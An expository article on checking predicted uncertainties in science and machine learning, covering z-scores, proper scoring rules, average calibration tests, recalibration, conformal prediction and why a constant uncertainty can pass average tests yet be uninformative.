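# Quality checks for predicted uncertainties: size, variation across inputs, and the problem of constant uncertainty

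## What a predicted uncertainty claims and how it can be checked

A predicted uncertainty is the error size, interval or confidence that a model reports with a single prediction to indicate how wrong that prediction may be. For example, a weather service gives the chance of rain, a chemistry model attaches an error bar to the energy of a molecule, and a language model, if asked, will give a confidence, such as 80%, in its answer. Much of the theory for grading predicted uncertainties began in meteorology around 1950. Statisticians, physicists, chemists and machine-learning researchers have since added their own tests, often with different names for the same thing.

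### Standard deviations, intervals and confidences

Scientists usually report uncertainty as a standard deviation. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) takes its definition from metrology, the science of measurement, where uncertainty is a number that describes how widely the plausible values of a quantity are spread. A prediction of 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 amounts to a claim that the error is a random draw from some distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The shape of that distribution is not specified, but it affects the range that contains 95% of the errors. That range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of zero if the errors are normal, and 1.65 if they are uniform.

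A 95% interval should contain the true value for 95% of predictions, but it doesn't indicate how far outside the interval the other true values fall. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) add in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that this 95% is a frequency over training sets and test cases taken together, so the interval may not contain the true value 95% of the time for a particular input. Converting between a standard deviation and an interval requires assuming a shape for the error distribution.

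The third form, a stated confidence, applies to answers that are either right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) expresses the claim formally as Pr(correct | C) = C, meaning that among all answers with confidence C, a share C should be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) gives the example of ten classifications at confidence 0.8, of which eight are expected to be right. A language model has three different confidence signals: the probability it assigns to its own words, the percentage it states when asked, and its hedging or refusals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that one of these can be well calibrated while another is not.

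Some models supply more than a standard deviation or an interval, such as a full probability distribution or an ensemble's differing predictions, but users mostly reduce these to one of the two. Other models supply less. For example, the distance from a new molecule to the nearest training example is a popular warning sign, but it does not estimate the size of the error until someone converts it to the error's units.

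### One prediction, one error

If the model predicts 10.0 ± 0.5 and the true value is 10.8, the error is 0.8, or 1.6 reported standard deviations. Normally distributed errors are at least that large about 11% of the time, so the reported uncertainty may be correct. It may also be far too small, since an error of 0.8 would be unremarkable if the right standard deviation were 1 or 2. A stated confidence is even harder to check from one prediction, because a confidence of 80% is consistent with both a right answer and a wrong one.

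Repeated measurements of the same molecule only partly help to check a predicted uncertainty. They show the measurement noise, but the model returns the same prediction every time, so its contribution to the error doesn't vary.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a formal version of this difficulty. A forecaster is individually calibrated if its predicted distribution is right for every input. Suppose that exact inputs never repeat and that a test based on finite data sometimes passes a given forecaster. Then there is another possible distribution of the data under which the forecaster is badly wrong at almost every input, and the test passes it at least as often.

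The reason is that, with at most one observation per input, we cannot tell whether each outcome is random or was drawn once in advance and then fixed. In the second case, a forecaster with full knowledge would report no uncertainty at all. Zhao and colleagues get around this by having the forecaster randomise its own predictions, but they concede that individual calibration is then a weaker property and that a separate incentive is still needed for narrow predictions.

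Everyone else pools predictions, and the errors a test can detect depend on which predictions are pooled. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a forecaster whose predicted median is too high for every man and too low for every woman. In a population that is half men and half women, half of the outcomes fall below the predicted median, as they should. When the same data are split by sex, the forecaster fails the test for both men and women. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) builds this into its definition of calibration. A calibrated prediction need only equal the average truth over some grouping of the inputs, and it can be far off for each member of a group.

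### The error model and the z-score

Most tests of a reported standard deviation rest on one short equation, which Pernot (2024) spells out in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*:

E = u × Z

The model is E = uZ, where E is the error (true value minus prediction), u is the predicted uncertainty, and Z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If the model holds, the z-scores E/u of many predictions should have mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the individual values of u. A mean of 0 indicates that the predictions are not systematically too high or too low, and a variance of 1 indicates that u has the right size. Physicists call the z-score the "pull". If the pulls have a standard deviation above 1, the predicted uncertainties are too small.

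Comparing the average squared error with the average squared uncertainty ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) demonstrates this with 5,000 artificial data points whose uncertainties are correct by construction. The ratio of the two averages is 0.98 and the variance of the z-scores (each error divided by its uncertainty) is 1.02, both close to the ideal of 1. When Pernot randomly shuffled the uncertainties among the predictions, the ratio stayed at 0.98, but the variance of the z-scores rose to 53.8.

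The equation implies that a small u mostly rules out large errors, but a large u is consistent with errors of any size, including tiny ones. The common expectation that small uncertainties go with small errors and large with large is therefore only half right. If the errors are normal, a prediction with u = 3 is closer to the truth than a prediction with u = 1 about one time in five.

Z can have any shape with the right mean and variance. A histogram of raw errors is a poor guide to that shape because it mixes errors drawn with different values of u. Even when Z is normal, varying u gives the raw errors a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. The z-scores remove this effect. Pernot examined nine published sets of chemical and materials predictions and rejected a normal Z for every one, which is a reason to distrust any test that assumes normality.

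If the reference values also have errors, the u in the equation has to combine both uncertainties as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, a model uncertainty of 0.3 and a laboratory uncertainty of 0.4 give a u of 0.5. If the prediction and its uncertainty both come from a small ensemble, u is itself a noisy estimate, so the variance of the z-scores should be above 1. For n normally distributed members, it should be about (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for an ensemble of five.

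A calibration test can sort the predictions by any variable A and check whether the variance of the z-scores is 1 at each value of A. If A is the predicted uncertainty u, the test checks consistency, which is calibration at each level of u. If A is an input feature, such as molecular mass, it checks adaptivity, which is calibration in each region of the inputs. Without grouping, the test checks only average calibration, which a model can reach when error bars that are too large offset others that are too small. Finer groups test calibration closer to the level of individual predictions, but each group contains fewer errors for estimating the variance. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, recommends at least 100 predictions per group and finds that heavy-tailed errors can require 1,000.

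### Noise, ignorance and errors of unequal size

Errors can come from noise in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with an unfamiliar coin. Even if one knew the coin was fair, the next flip would be unpredictable, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is epistemic uncertainty, which a thousand flips would nearly remove.

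Haußmann and colleagues write the total variance of an outcome as the sum of the average variance within each candidate model (aleatoric) and the variance between the candidates' mean predictions (epistemic). Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The variance within each candidate is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the variance between them is 0.01, and the total is 0.25. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example where the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half, so the variance is again 0.25, but they could remove all of it by checking a dictionary.

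The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance that remains once the inputs are known, and everything else as epistemic. A die roll is then pure noise for a model with no information about the throw, but has no noise for a model given every relevant physical quantity. Haußmann and colleagues agree that more information could remove the noise from a die roll, but not from radioactive decay, where quantum mechanics leaves nothing further to measure. The amount of epistemic uncertainty also depends on how it is measured. In the kichwa case, two candidates remain, each certain and contradicting the other. *Position* (2025), a critique of the aleatoric-epistemic distinction, points out that epistemic uncertainty in such a case is maximal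 if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by the number of candidates left.

Textbooks often define the epistemic part of uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition fails when the extra data are of the same kind as the old. In Young's example, inputs fall in two regions, but every training example comes from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect in region 0. One example from region 1 would reveal the bit, but even a million more from region 0 would give no information about it. Any model can have this kind of uncertainty when it gets questions from outside its training data.

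A test of u cannot separate the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the error, because it uses only their sum. It can detect whether the typical size of that sum varies with the input. Errors are homoscedastic if their typical size is the same for every input and heteroscedastic if it varies. A kitchen scale that is off by about 2 grams at any load has homoscedastic errors. A scale that is off by about 1% of the load has heteroscedastic errors, about 1 gram for a small onion and 10 grams for a bag of flour. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) applies the two terms only to the aleatoric part, but the epistemic part varies too. For example, a straight line fitted to ten equally noisy points is less certain at its ends than in the middle. Here, both terms describe the errors, not the predicted uncertainties. A model can predict the same uncertainty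 for every input even when its errors are heteroscedastic, and much of the dispute over quality checks is about this case.

### Proper scoring rules

Instead of testing the claim piece by piece, one can grade the whole forecast with a single number. A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a forecast distribution P once the outcome y is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the condition that makes such a rule trustworthy. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty of forecast P when outcomes really follow Q. The rule is proper if

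S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty then has no better option than to report the probabilities it actually holds.

The oldest example for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. The absolute distance |p − y| is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Its expected penalty is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to assess the stated confidence of 15 leading language models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Some papers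 sum the squared differences over both outcomes, which doubles every score, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

The log score is −log p(y), the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. It is much harsher on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 costs 4.6 (in natural logarithms) and one at 0.999 costs 6.9, with no upper limit, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. For a normal forecast, Pernot writes the average log score in terms of z-scores:

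½ (mean of z² + mean of ln u² + ln 2π)

Larger error bars reduce the first term and increase the second. If all predictions share a single u, the sum of the two terms is smallest when u² equals the mean squared error. The formula assumes a normal distribution, but a standard deviation alone does not specify the distribution's shape.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the favourite of meteorologists for quantities such as temperature:

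CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. The result has the units of the outcome, and for a forecast with no uncertainty it reduces to the absolute error. The CRPS penalizes outcomes far from the forecast less heavily than the log score does. Under a normal forecast, an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean adds 50 (half the square of ten) to the log score, but its CRPS is about 9.4u.

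All three rules are strictly proper, so each gives the true distribution the best average score in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Since real forecasts are imperfect, the choice of rule affects which faults are penalized most.

### Three questions and four views

Checks on predicted uncertainties can test whether their size matches the errors, whether they vary across inputs as the errors do, and how they change on inputs unlike the model's training data. People disagree about how many of these checks uncertainties must pass to count as good.

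The least demanding view is that uncertainties should match the errors on average over a whole test set. Others hold that uncertainties should also be informative, meaning small where possible and different for different inputs, because a constant uncertainty can pass an average test but gives the user no information specific to any one prediction. A stricter view, which Pernot defends for chemistry, is that uncertainties should be right for each kind of input. Some users care mainly that the riskier of two predictions has the larger uncertainty, whatever the scale.

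Some of this disagreement is about what the uncertainties are for. Pernot observes that a chemist who only wants to find where predictions are unreliable and collect more data there can use less well-calibrated uncertainties than one who will act on the predicted value for a particular molecule.

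## The view that uncertainties should match the errors on average

The least demanding view is that predicted uncertainties are good if their overall size matches that of the errors on a test set. Overall size matters in practice because underestimated uncertainty is potentially dangerous and overestimated uncertainty is wasteful, as Pernot (2022) explains in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*.

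There are good reasons to hold this view. Average calibration has a known target value, so a model can pass or fail on its own rather than only score better or worse than another model. A few dozen test cases are enough to reveal gross errors. Split conformal prediction guarantees the right average coverage whatever the model. Some users need only that average. For example, a delivery company that promises a time window and pays a fixed refund for every miss can calculate its expected refunds from the average coverage alone. Cotton (2026) is otherwise critical in *Marginally Useful*, but grants that methods with guaranteed coverage are often ideal for tasks such as drawing up shortlists or detecting novel cases.

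### Four tests of average calibration

Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, but the uncertainty given for every prediction is 1. These uncertainties are half the right size.

The simplest test compares the mean squared error with the mean squared uncertainty, also called the mean predicted variance. The two should be equal if the errors average zero. Here they are 4 and 1, so the uncertainties are too small by a factor of 2, the square root of the ratio. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) discusses a relative version, which takes the square root of both averages, subtracts the error root from the uncertainty root, and divides the result by the uncertainty root. The target is 0, but the scale is asymmetric, since uncertainties at half the right size score −1 and uncertainties at twice the right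 size score +0.5.

The second test uses z-scores, which divide each error by its own predicted uncertainty and so keep the pairing that the first test does not use. In the example, the variance of the z-scores is 4 instead of 1. Some authors use the mean squared z-score, which also has a target of 1 but includes systematic error. If every prediction is too low by one reported standard deviation, and the scatter around that offset matches the reported standard deviation, the variance of the z-scores is 1 and their mean square is 2.

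The statistic won't be exactly 1 on a finite test set, so the tester needs a margin. Pernot gets one by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test cases with replacement and recomputing the statistic on each. The model passes if a 95% interval built from these results contains 1.

The third test is interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside their predicted intervals. A 95% interval built from the reported uncertainty of 1 extends 1.96 either side of the prediction. That is only 0.98 true standard deviations, so the interval contains about 67% of the true values. Coverage would be 99.99% if the uncertainties were twice the right size and 100% if they were ten times the right size, so it barely distinguishes the two cases. Pernot therefore recommends also dividing the average width of the predicted intervals by the width of the range that holds 95% of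 the actual errors. This ratio is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) checks many levels at once with a calibration curve. For a level such as 0.9, the tester finds the value below which each forecast places 90% of its probability, then calculates the share of outcomes at or below their forecast's value. The curve plots the observed share against each level and should follow the diagonal. Uncertainties that are too small put the curve above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels, and uncertainties that are too large do the reverse. In both cases the curve still passes through the midpoint, where the level and the observed share are both 0.5. A curve that misses this point indicates predictions that are systematically too high or too low.

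| Test (normal errors, mean zero) | Right size | Half the right size | Twice the right size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error ÷ mean squared uncertainty | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared z-score | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 95% | 67% | 99.99% |
| Coverage of the 50% interval | 50% | 26% | 82% |
| Calibration curve at level 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| Calibration curve at level 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.995 |

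Kuleshov and colleagues sum the squared gaps between the curve and the diagonal into a single calibration error. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2021) averages the absolute gaps instead, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. Both the curve and the coverage test need intervals or full distributions. If a model reports only a standard deviation, the tester has to assume a shape for the errors, and the model may fail because that assumption is wrong.

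### How much data the tests need

Predicted uncertainties that are wrong by a factor of two are easy to detect with 50 test cases. Correct 95% intervals should contain 47 or 48 of the true values, while intervals half as wide should contain about 34. Intervals that are too wide are harder to detect at the 95% level, because correct intervals contain all 50 true values about 8% of the time. 50% intervals work better for this, because doubling the uncertainties raises the expected count from 25 to 41.

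Small calibration errors take far more data to detect. Pernot calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that a 95% interval really covers 90% requires about 200 cases, or more than 2,000 if the gap is one percentage point. For a 50% interval that really covers 45%, the number is about 800. Tests on the variance of z-scores need similar numbers. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024) recommends coverage for large datasets, where it is more reliable than the mean squared z-score and takes less computation to test because it needs no bootstrapping.

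These numbers also support testing the average first, because splitting a test set into groups leaves fewer errors in each. Pernot warns that small groups may each look acceptable even when the whole set fails, and argues that a model that fails on average cannot be considered calibrated at a finer scale.

### Multiplying every uncertainty by one factor

The usual repair for a wrong overall size is to multiply all the uncertainties by one number s, fitted on held-out data. If the fit minimises the log score for normal forecasts, the answer has a simple formula:

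s² = mean of (error / uncertainty)²

So s is the square root of the mean squared z-score. In the example above, s is 2, and multiplying the predicted uncertainties by 2 brings the mean squared z-score to exactly 1 on the data used for the fit. A separate test set can show whether it stays near 1 on new data.

*From Pixels to Newtons* (2026), which predicts the forces inside patients' joints from ordinary video, fits one such factor for each of the three directions of force. The factors for each patient are fitted only on the other patients' data. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) uses a single factor for both the energies and the forces of a set of atoms. Forces are derivatives of the energy, so stretching the ensemble's energies around their mean stretches its forces around their mean by the same factor. One factor is therefore enough for both if the only fault in the uncertainties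 is their overall scale.

That condition matters because multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor leaves the ratio between any two unchanged. If the predicted uncertainty for molecule A is twice that for molecule B, it will still be twice as large after rescaling, even if that ratio is wrong. *Fast covariance-free spatiotemporal modeling via coarse-to-fine learning* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own global adjustment, which corrects the overall scale of the predicted variance but not how it varies across locations.

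Kuleshov and colleagues use a more flexible correction that relabels the probability levels. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the values that the model gives as its 95% level, those values become the 80% level. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the held-out data, does this for all levels together. With enough data from the same source, the result is calibrated on average. In tests on eight standard datasets, the method reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six and slightly increased it on the other two.

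They also simulated a grocer who orders perishable stock using demand forecasts. The grocer earned $61,690 per store with the recalibrated model, $60,894 with an ensemble of networks, and $60,082 with another standard method. This suggests that recalibration has some practical value, but the gain over the ensemble is only 1.3%, and they give no figure for the same model without recalibration.

### Split conformal prediction

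Conformal prediction goes further and gives a guarantee for finite data. In the split version that Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe, the steps for a 90% interval are:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases, and train the model on the first.
2. Compute the absolute error of the model's prediction for every case in the calibration set.
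3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as q, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 500 calibration cases, 0.9 × 501 is 450.9, so q is the 451st smallest error. The proof rests on ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ordering. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or 90.02%. In general, for a permitted miss rate α,

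1 − α ≤ P(true value in interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper bound also requires that no two errors tie. Nothing in the argument depends on the model being good or the errors being normal. A bad model simply gets wide intervals. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k exceeds n and the 90% interval has to be infinitely wide.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 500 calibration cases, the true coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives 500 as a typical size. The guarantee does not hold if the new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases.

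In this basic version, every interval has the same width, 2q, because q does not depend on the new input. Aditi and Becker (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* that such intervals may be too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones. Suppose the errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 for the easy half of the inputs and 3 for the hard half. An interval of about ±3.84 then covers 90% of all cases, but nearly 100% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones.

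This procedure ignores any uncertainties the model reports, since step 2 uses only the predictions. Cotton points out that two forecasters with the same predictions get identical conformal intervals, even if they make very different claims about their accuracy. He also considers a user who turns the pooled errors into a full forecast distribution, which is the same for every input apart from its centre. He calculates that, compared with a forecaster that knows the true distribution of the errors at each input, the expected loss in log score is exactly the mutual information between the error and the input, a measure of how much the input reveals about the error. This loss is zero if the errors have the same distribution at every input; otherwise, no amount of calibration data reduces it.

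Angelopoulos and Bates let the width vary by dividing each calibration error by the model's reported uncertainty before sorting. The interval for a new input is then the prediction plus or minus q times the reported uncertainty for that input. Coverage is still guaranteed on average over all inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the result that coverage cannot be guaranteed at each input without further assumptions. But the average guarantee holds even if the reported uncertainties are worthless. Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge that conformal sets built from random noise are useless despite having the right coverage.

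### Random uncertainties that pass

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, use this weakness to argue against defining calibration by the calibration curve. They construct a forecaster whose uncertainties are unrelated to the outcomes and prove that its curve is perfect.

In their example the outcome y is always a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster ignores the input. It draws its own random number z from the same normal distribution, independently of y, and forecasts a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with scale |z|. (The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, like the normal, but has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite.)

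The forecast probability of an outcome at or below y is F(y/|z|), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the Cauchy distribution with scale 1. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows that same distribution, and taking the absolute value of z doesn't change this because y is symmetric around 0. So F(y/|z|) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For every level p, exactly a share p of the outcomes therefore fall at or below the forecast's p-level, which makes the calibration curve the diagonal.

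The individual forecasts are very poor. The forecaster's 90% interval is ±6.31|z|, whereas the correct one is always ±1.64. When |z| is 0.1, the interval shrinks to ±0.63 and contains the outcome only 47% of the time. When |z| is 2, it grows to ±12.6 and almost always contains the outcome. These errors cancel, so on average the intervals contain the outcome exactly 90% of the time. Levi and colleagues chose the Cauchy distribution because it makes the proof short. They state that a version with normal forecasts also exists, though it has no such familiar form.

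Their experiment shows that recalibration can also make uninformative uncertainties appear calibrated. They generated 50,000 points with x uniform between 0.1 and 1, and y normal with mean x and standard deviation x, so the correct uncertainty at each point is x. They trained a four-layer network to predict y, but used random numbers between 1 and 10 as its uncertainties. These numbers were unrelated to x and at least as large as the largest true uncertainty. They then recalibrated them with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, using 6,000 separate points. Afterwards the calibration curve lay almost on the diagonal, but the recalibrated uncertainties were still uncorrelated with the true ones.

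This outcome was to be expected, because the observed share of outcomes can only rise with the stated level and isotonic regression can fit any rising curve. A comparison in an appendix to the paper's 2019 preprint is more worrying in practice. Levi and colleagues also trained a network to predict its uncertainties, and it learned the true noise almost perfectly. After recalibration, its curve was nearly indistinguishable from the one for random numbers. They also got a near-perfect curve from random uncertainties on a real task, locating objects in images of road scenes.

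Multiplying by one factor also failed to make the random uncertainties informative, since they stayed uncorrelated with the true noise. Comparing errors with uncertainties within bins of similar predicted uncertainty revealed the problem. On the road scenes, where the network had learned its uncertainties, both repairs worked well even by this stricter check, and the factors needed were only 1.1 to 1.2. The objection is that a good curve does not prove the uncertainties are good, which is no reason to stop recalibrating.

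Using two average tests together would also have exposed the random numbers in the synthetic experiment. If the network predicts the mean of y perfectly, a factor of about 0.19 brings their mean squared z-score to 1. The mean squared error is then 0.37 and the mean squared uncertainty 1.37, so the simplest test fails badly. Whenever uncertainties vary independently of the errors, no single factor can satisfy both tests. In real data, heavy tails can also make the two tests disagree, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate further but isn't conclusive.

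### Average calibration as a first check

Kuleshov and colleagues say that calibration, which the curve measures, is not enough for a useful forecast. Their example is a forecaster that ignores the input and always reports the overall distribution of outcomes. They also ask for sharpness, meaning small uncertainties on average. The Cauchy forecaster would do badly on sharpness, because its 90% intervals extend about 5.0 either side on average, three times as far as they need to.

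Pernot answers Levi and colleagues in a similar way, saying that the two groups use the same name for different tests. One tests calibration on average, and the other tests calibration at each level of uncertainty. Elsewhere Pernot calls average calibration "a necessary condition that is too often overlooked", which seems right. The Cauchy example shows that a good curve doesn't guarantee trustworthy individual uncertainties, but a bad curve still indicates a problem, as when a model's 95% intervals contain only 67% of the true values.

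A constant uncertainty of the right size is harder to reject than a random one because it passes both tests at once, which the random numbers could not. Levi and colleagues themselves concede that it might be acceptable to call it calibrated. Pernot notes that when all the uncertainties are equal, someone with only the errors and uncertainties can do little more than compare the variance of the errors with the squared uncertainty. Checking whether the constant is right for particular kinds of prediction requires more information, such as the predicted values.

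## The view that uncertainties should also be informative

Some researchers want predicted uncertainties to be informative as well as calibrated on average, so they consider a constant uncertainty inadequate even when it is the right size. Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction using Ensembles of Message Passing*, agree that a constant uncertainty equal to the average error is well calibrated, but call it "clearly not very useful".

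### A constant that passes the average tests

In the earlier example, the model's errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 for the easy half of the inputs and 3 for the hard half. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A constant uncertainty of √5 (about 2.24) therefore passes the first two tests of average calibration exactly. The mean squared uncertainty equals the mean squared error, and the mean squared z-score is 1.

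A constant can also have the right coverage. Intervals of ±4.93 contain 95% of all the true values, but nearly 100% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. The correct half-widths are 1.96 for easy inputs and 5.88 for hard ones. Their average is 3.92, so the correct intervals are a fifth shorter on average and also have the right coverage for each kind of input. (The constant has to be wider than 1.96 × 2.24 = 4.38, which would cover only 93%, because errors of two sizes mixed together have heavier tails than a normal distribution.)

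The difference matters when someone has to act on the predictions. Suppose a chemist can use a prediction only if its error is below 2, which is true for 95% of the easy inputs and 50% of the hard ones. With the correct uncertainties, the chemist can use the predictions for the easy inputs and run laboratory measurements for the hard ones. With a constant uncertainty, the chemist knows only that about 72% of all errors are below 2 and has no reason to treat any prediction differently.

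Pernot describes a case where coverage did not distinguish a constant uncertainty term from a better, varying one. Proppe and Kircher predicted 212 reaction rates with two versions of an uncertainty model. One used a constant for the part of the error that comes from the model's form, and the other let that part vary. Both versions produced 95% intervals that contained 99% of the reference values. Proppe and Kircher preferred the second because its uncertainties followed the scatter of the errors much more closely.

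### The cost of the best constant

The log score gives the missing information a price. If the errors at some input are normal with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is normal with uncertainty u, the expected log score at that input is

½ (σ²/u² + ln u² + ln 2π)

A forecaster who reports the correct uncertainty at every input has u = σ, so the first term is always 1. The average score over all inputs is then

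½ (1 + mean of ln σ² + ln 2π)

A forecaster who has to use one constant does best by setting u² to the mean of σ². The first term again averages 1, and the score is

½ (1 + ln of the mean σ² + ln 2π)

Subtracting one from the other gives the cost of the best constant:

cost = ½ (ln of the mean σ² − mean of ln σ²)

For the easy and hard inputs, this difference is ½ (ln 5 − ½ ln 9), or 0.26 nats, the unit of the log score with natural logarithms. The difference is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if the errors have the same standard deviation at every input.

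For comparison, suppose a forecaster's uncertainties varied correctly between inputs but were all too small by the same percentage. They would have to be about 35% too small to cause the same loss. In this example, ignoring the difference between easy and hard inputs does as much harm as a large error in overall size, but the average tests detect only the error in size.

A constant forecast that has the heavy-tailed distribution of the pooled errors, instead of a normal one, reduces the extra loss slightly, to about 0.19 nats. This is the mutual information between the error and the kind of input, which Cotton derived for conformal forecasts, and no forecast that treats all inputs alike can have a smaller extra loss.

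### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), the best-known statement of this view, comes from meteorology and proposes that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can achieve perfect sharpness by reporting no uncertainty. Calibration has to come first because it also depends on the outcomes.

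An example from Gneiting's lecture slides compares two calibrated forecasters. Each day, a number m is drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from N(m,1). The ideal forecaster knows m and forecasts N(m,1). The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and forecasts N(0,2) every day. The climatological forecast is calibrated because the outcomes follow N(0,2) in the long run, but its 90% intervals extend 2.33 either side of the mean, compared with 1.64 for the ideal forecaster. The average CRPS of a correct normal forecast is its standard deviation divided by √π, which gives 0.80 for the climatological forecaster and 0.56 for the ideal one.

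Both of these forecasters report a constant uncertainty. The ideal forecaster is more informative because its predictions are better centred, and its error bars don't need to vary. In a similar example from Pernot, a method's errors follow a straight-line trend and one fixed interval describes them all. The interval is calibrated over the whole set, but it is too wide and off centre among positive calculated values. Once Pernot removes the trend from the predictions, a single interval works everywhere. Low sharpness can therefore be a fault of the predictions as well as of the uncertainties.

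Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a calibrated method sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast such as climatology. Pernot notes that the measure chemists use has no threshold that separates sharp from unsharp methods, so it is useful only for comparing methods. Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, add that such a comparison is fair only between calibrated methods at the same confidence level.

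The usual measure in chemistry is

sharpness = √(mean of u²)

where smaller is better. This formula has a drawback. The simplest test of average calibration requires the mean of u² to equal the mean squared error, so any method that passes has a sharpness equal to its root mean squared error. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the constant uncertainty and the correct ones both have a sharpness of 2.24. Among calibrated methods, this measure can only reward better predictions, and an even lower value means that the uncertainties are too small.

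Dai and colleagues cite a test by Tran and colleagues on adsorption energies, which measure how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, makes many predictions with random parts of a neural network switched off and uses their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Its sharpness was 0.09 eV (electronvolts), compared with 0.14 eV for an ensemble of networks. But both had a mean absolute error of about 0.20 eV, and the root mean squared error can't be lower than the mean absolute error. Both methods therefore reported uncertainties that were too small, and Monte Carlo dropout, the sharper method, was further off.

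Gruich, Madhavan and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on a larger set of adsorption energies. Of the three methods they tested, an ensemble was the sharpest, at 0.168 eV, and also the least calibrated. The underlying network's mean absolute error was 0.651 eV.

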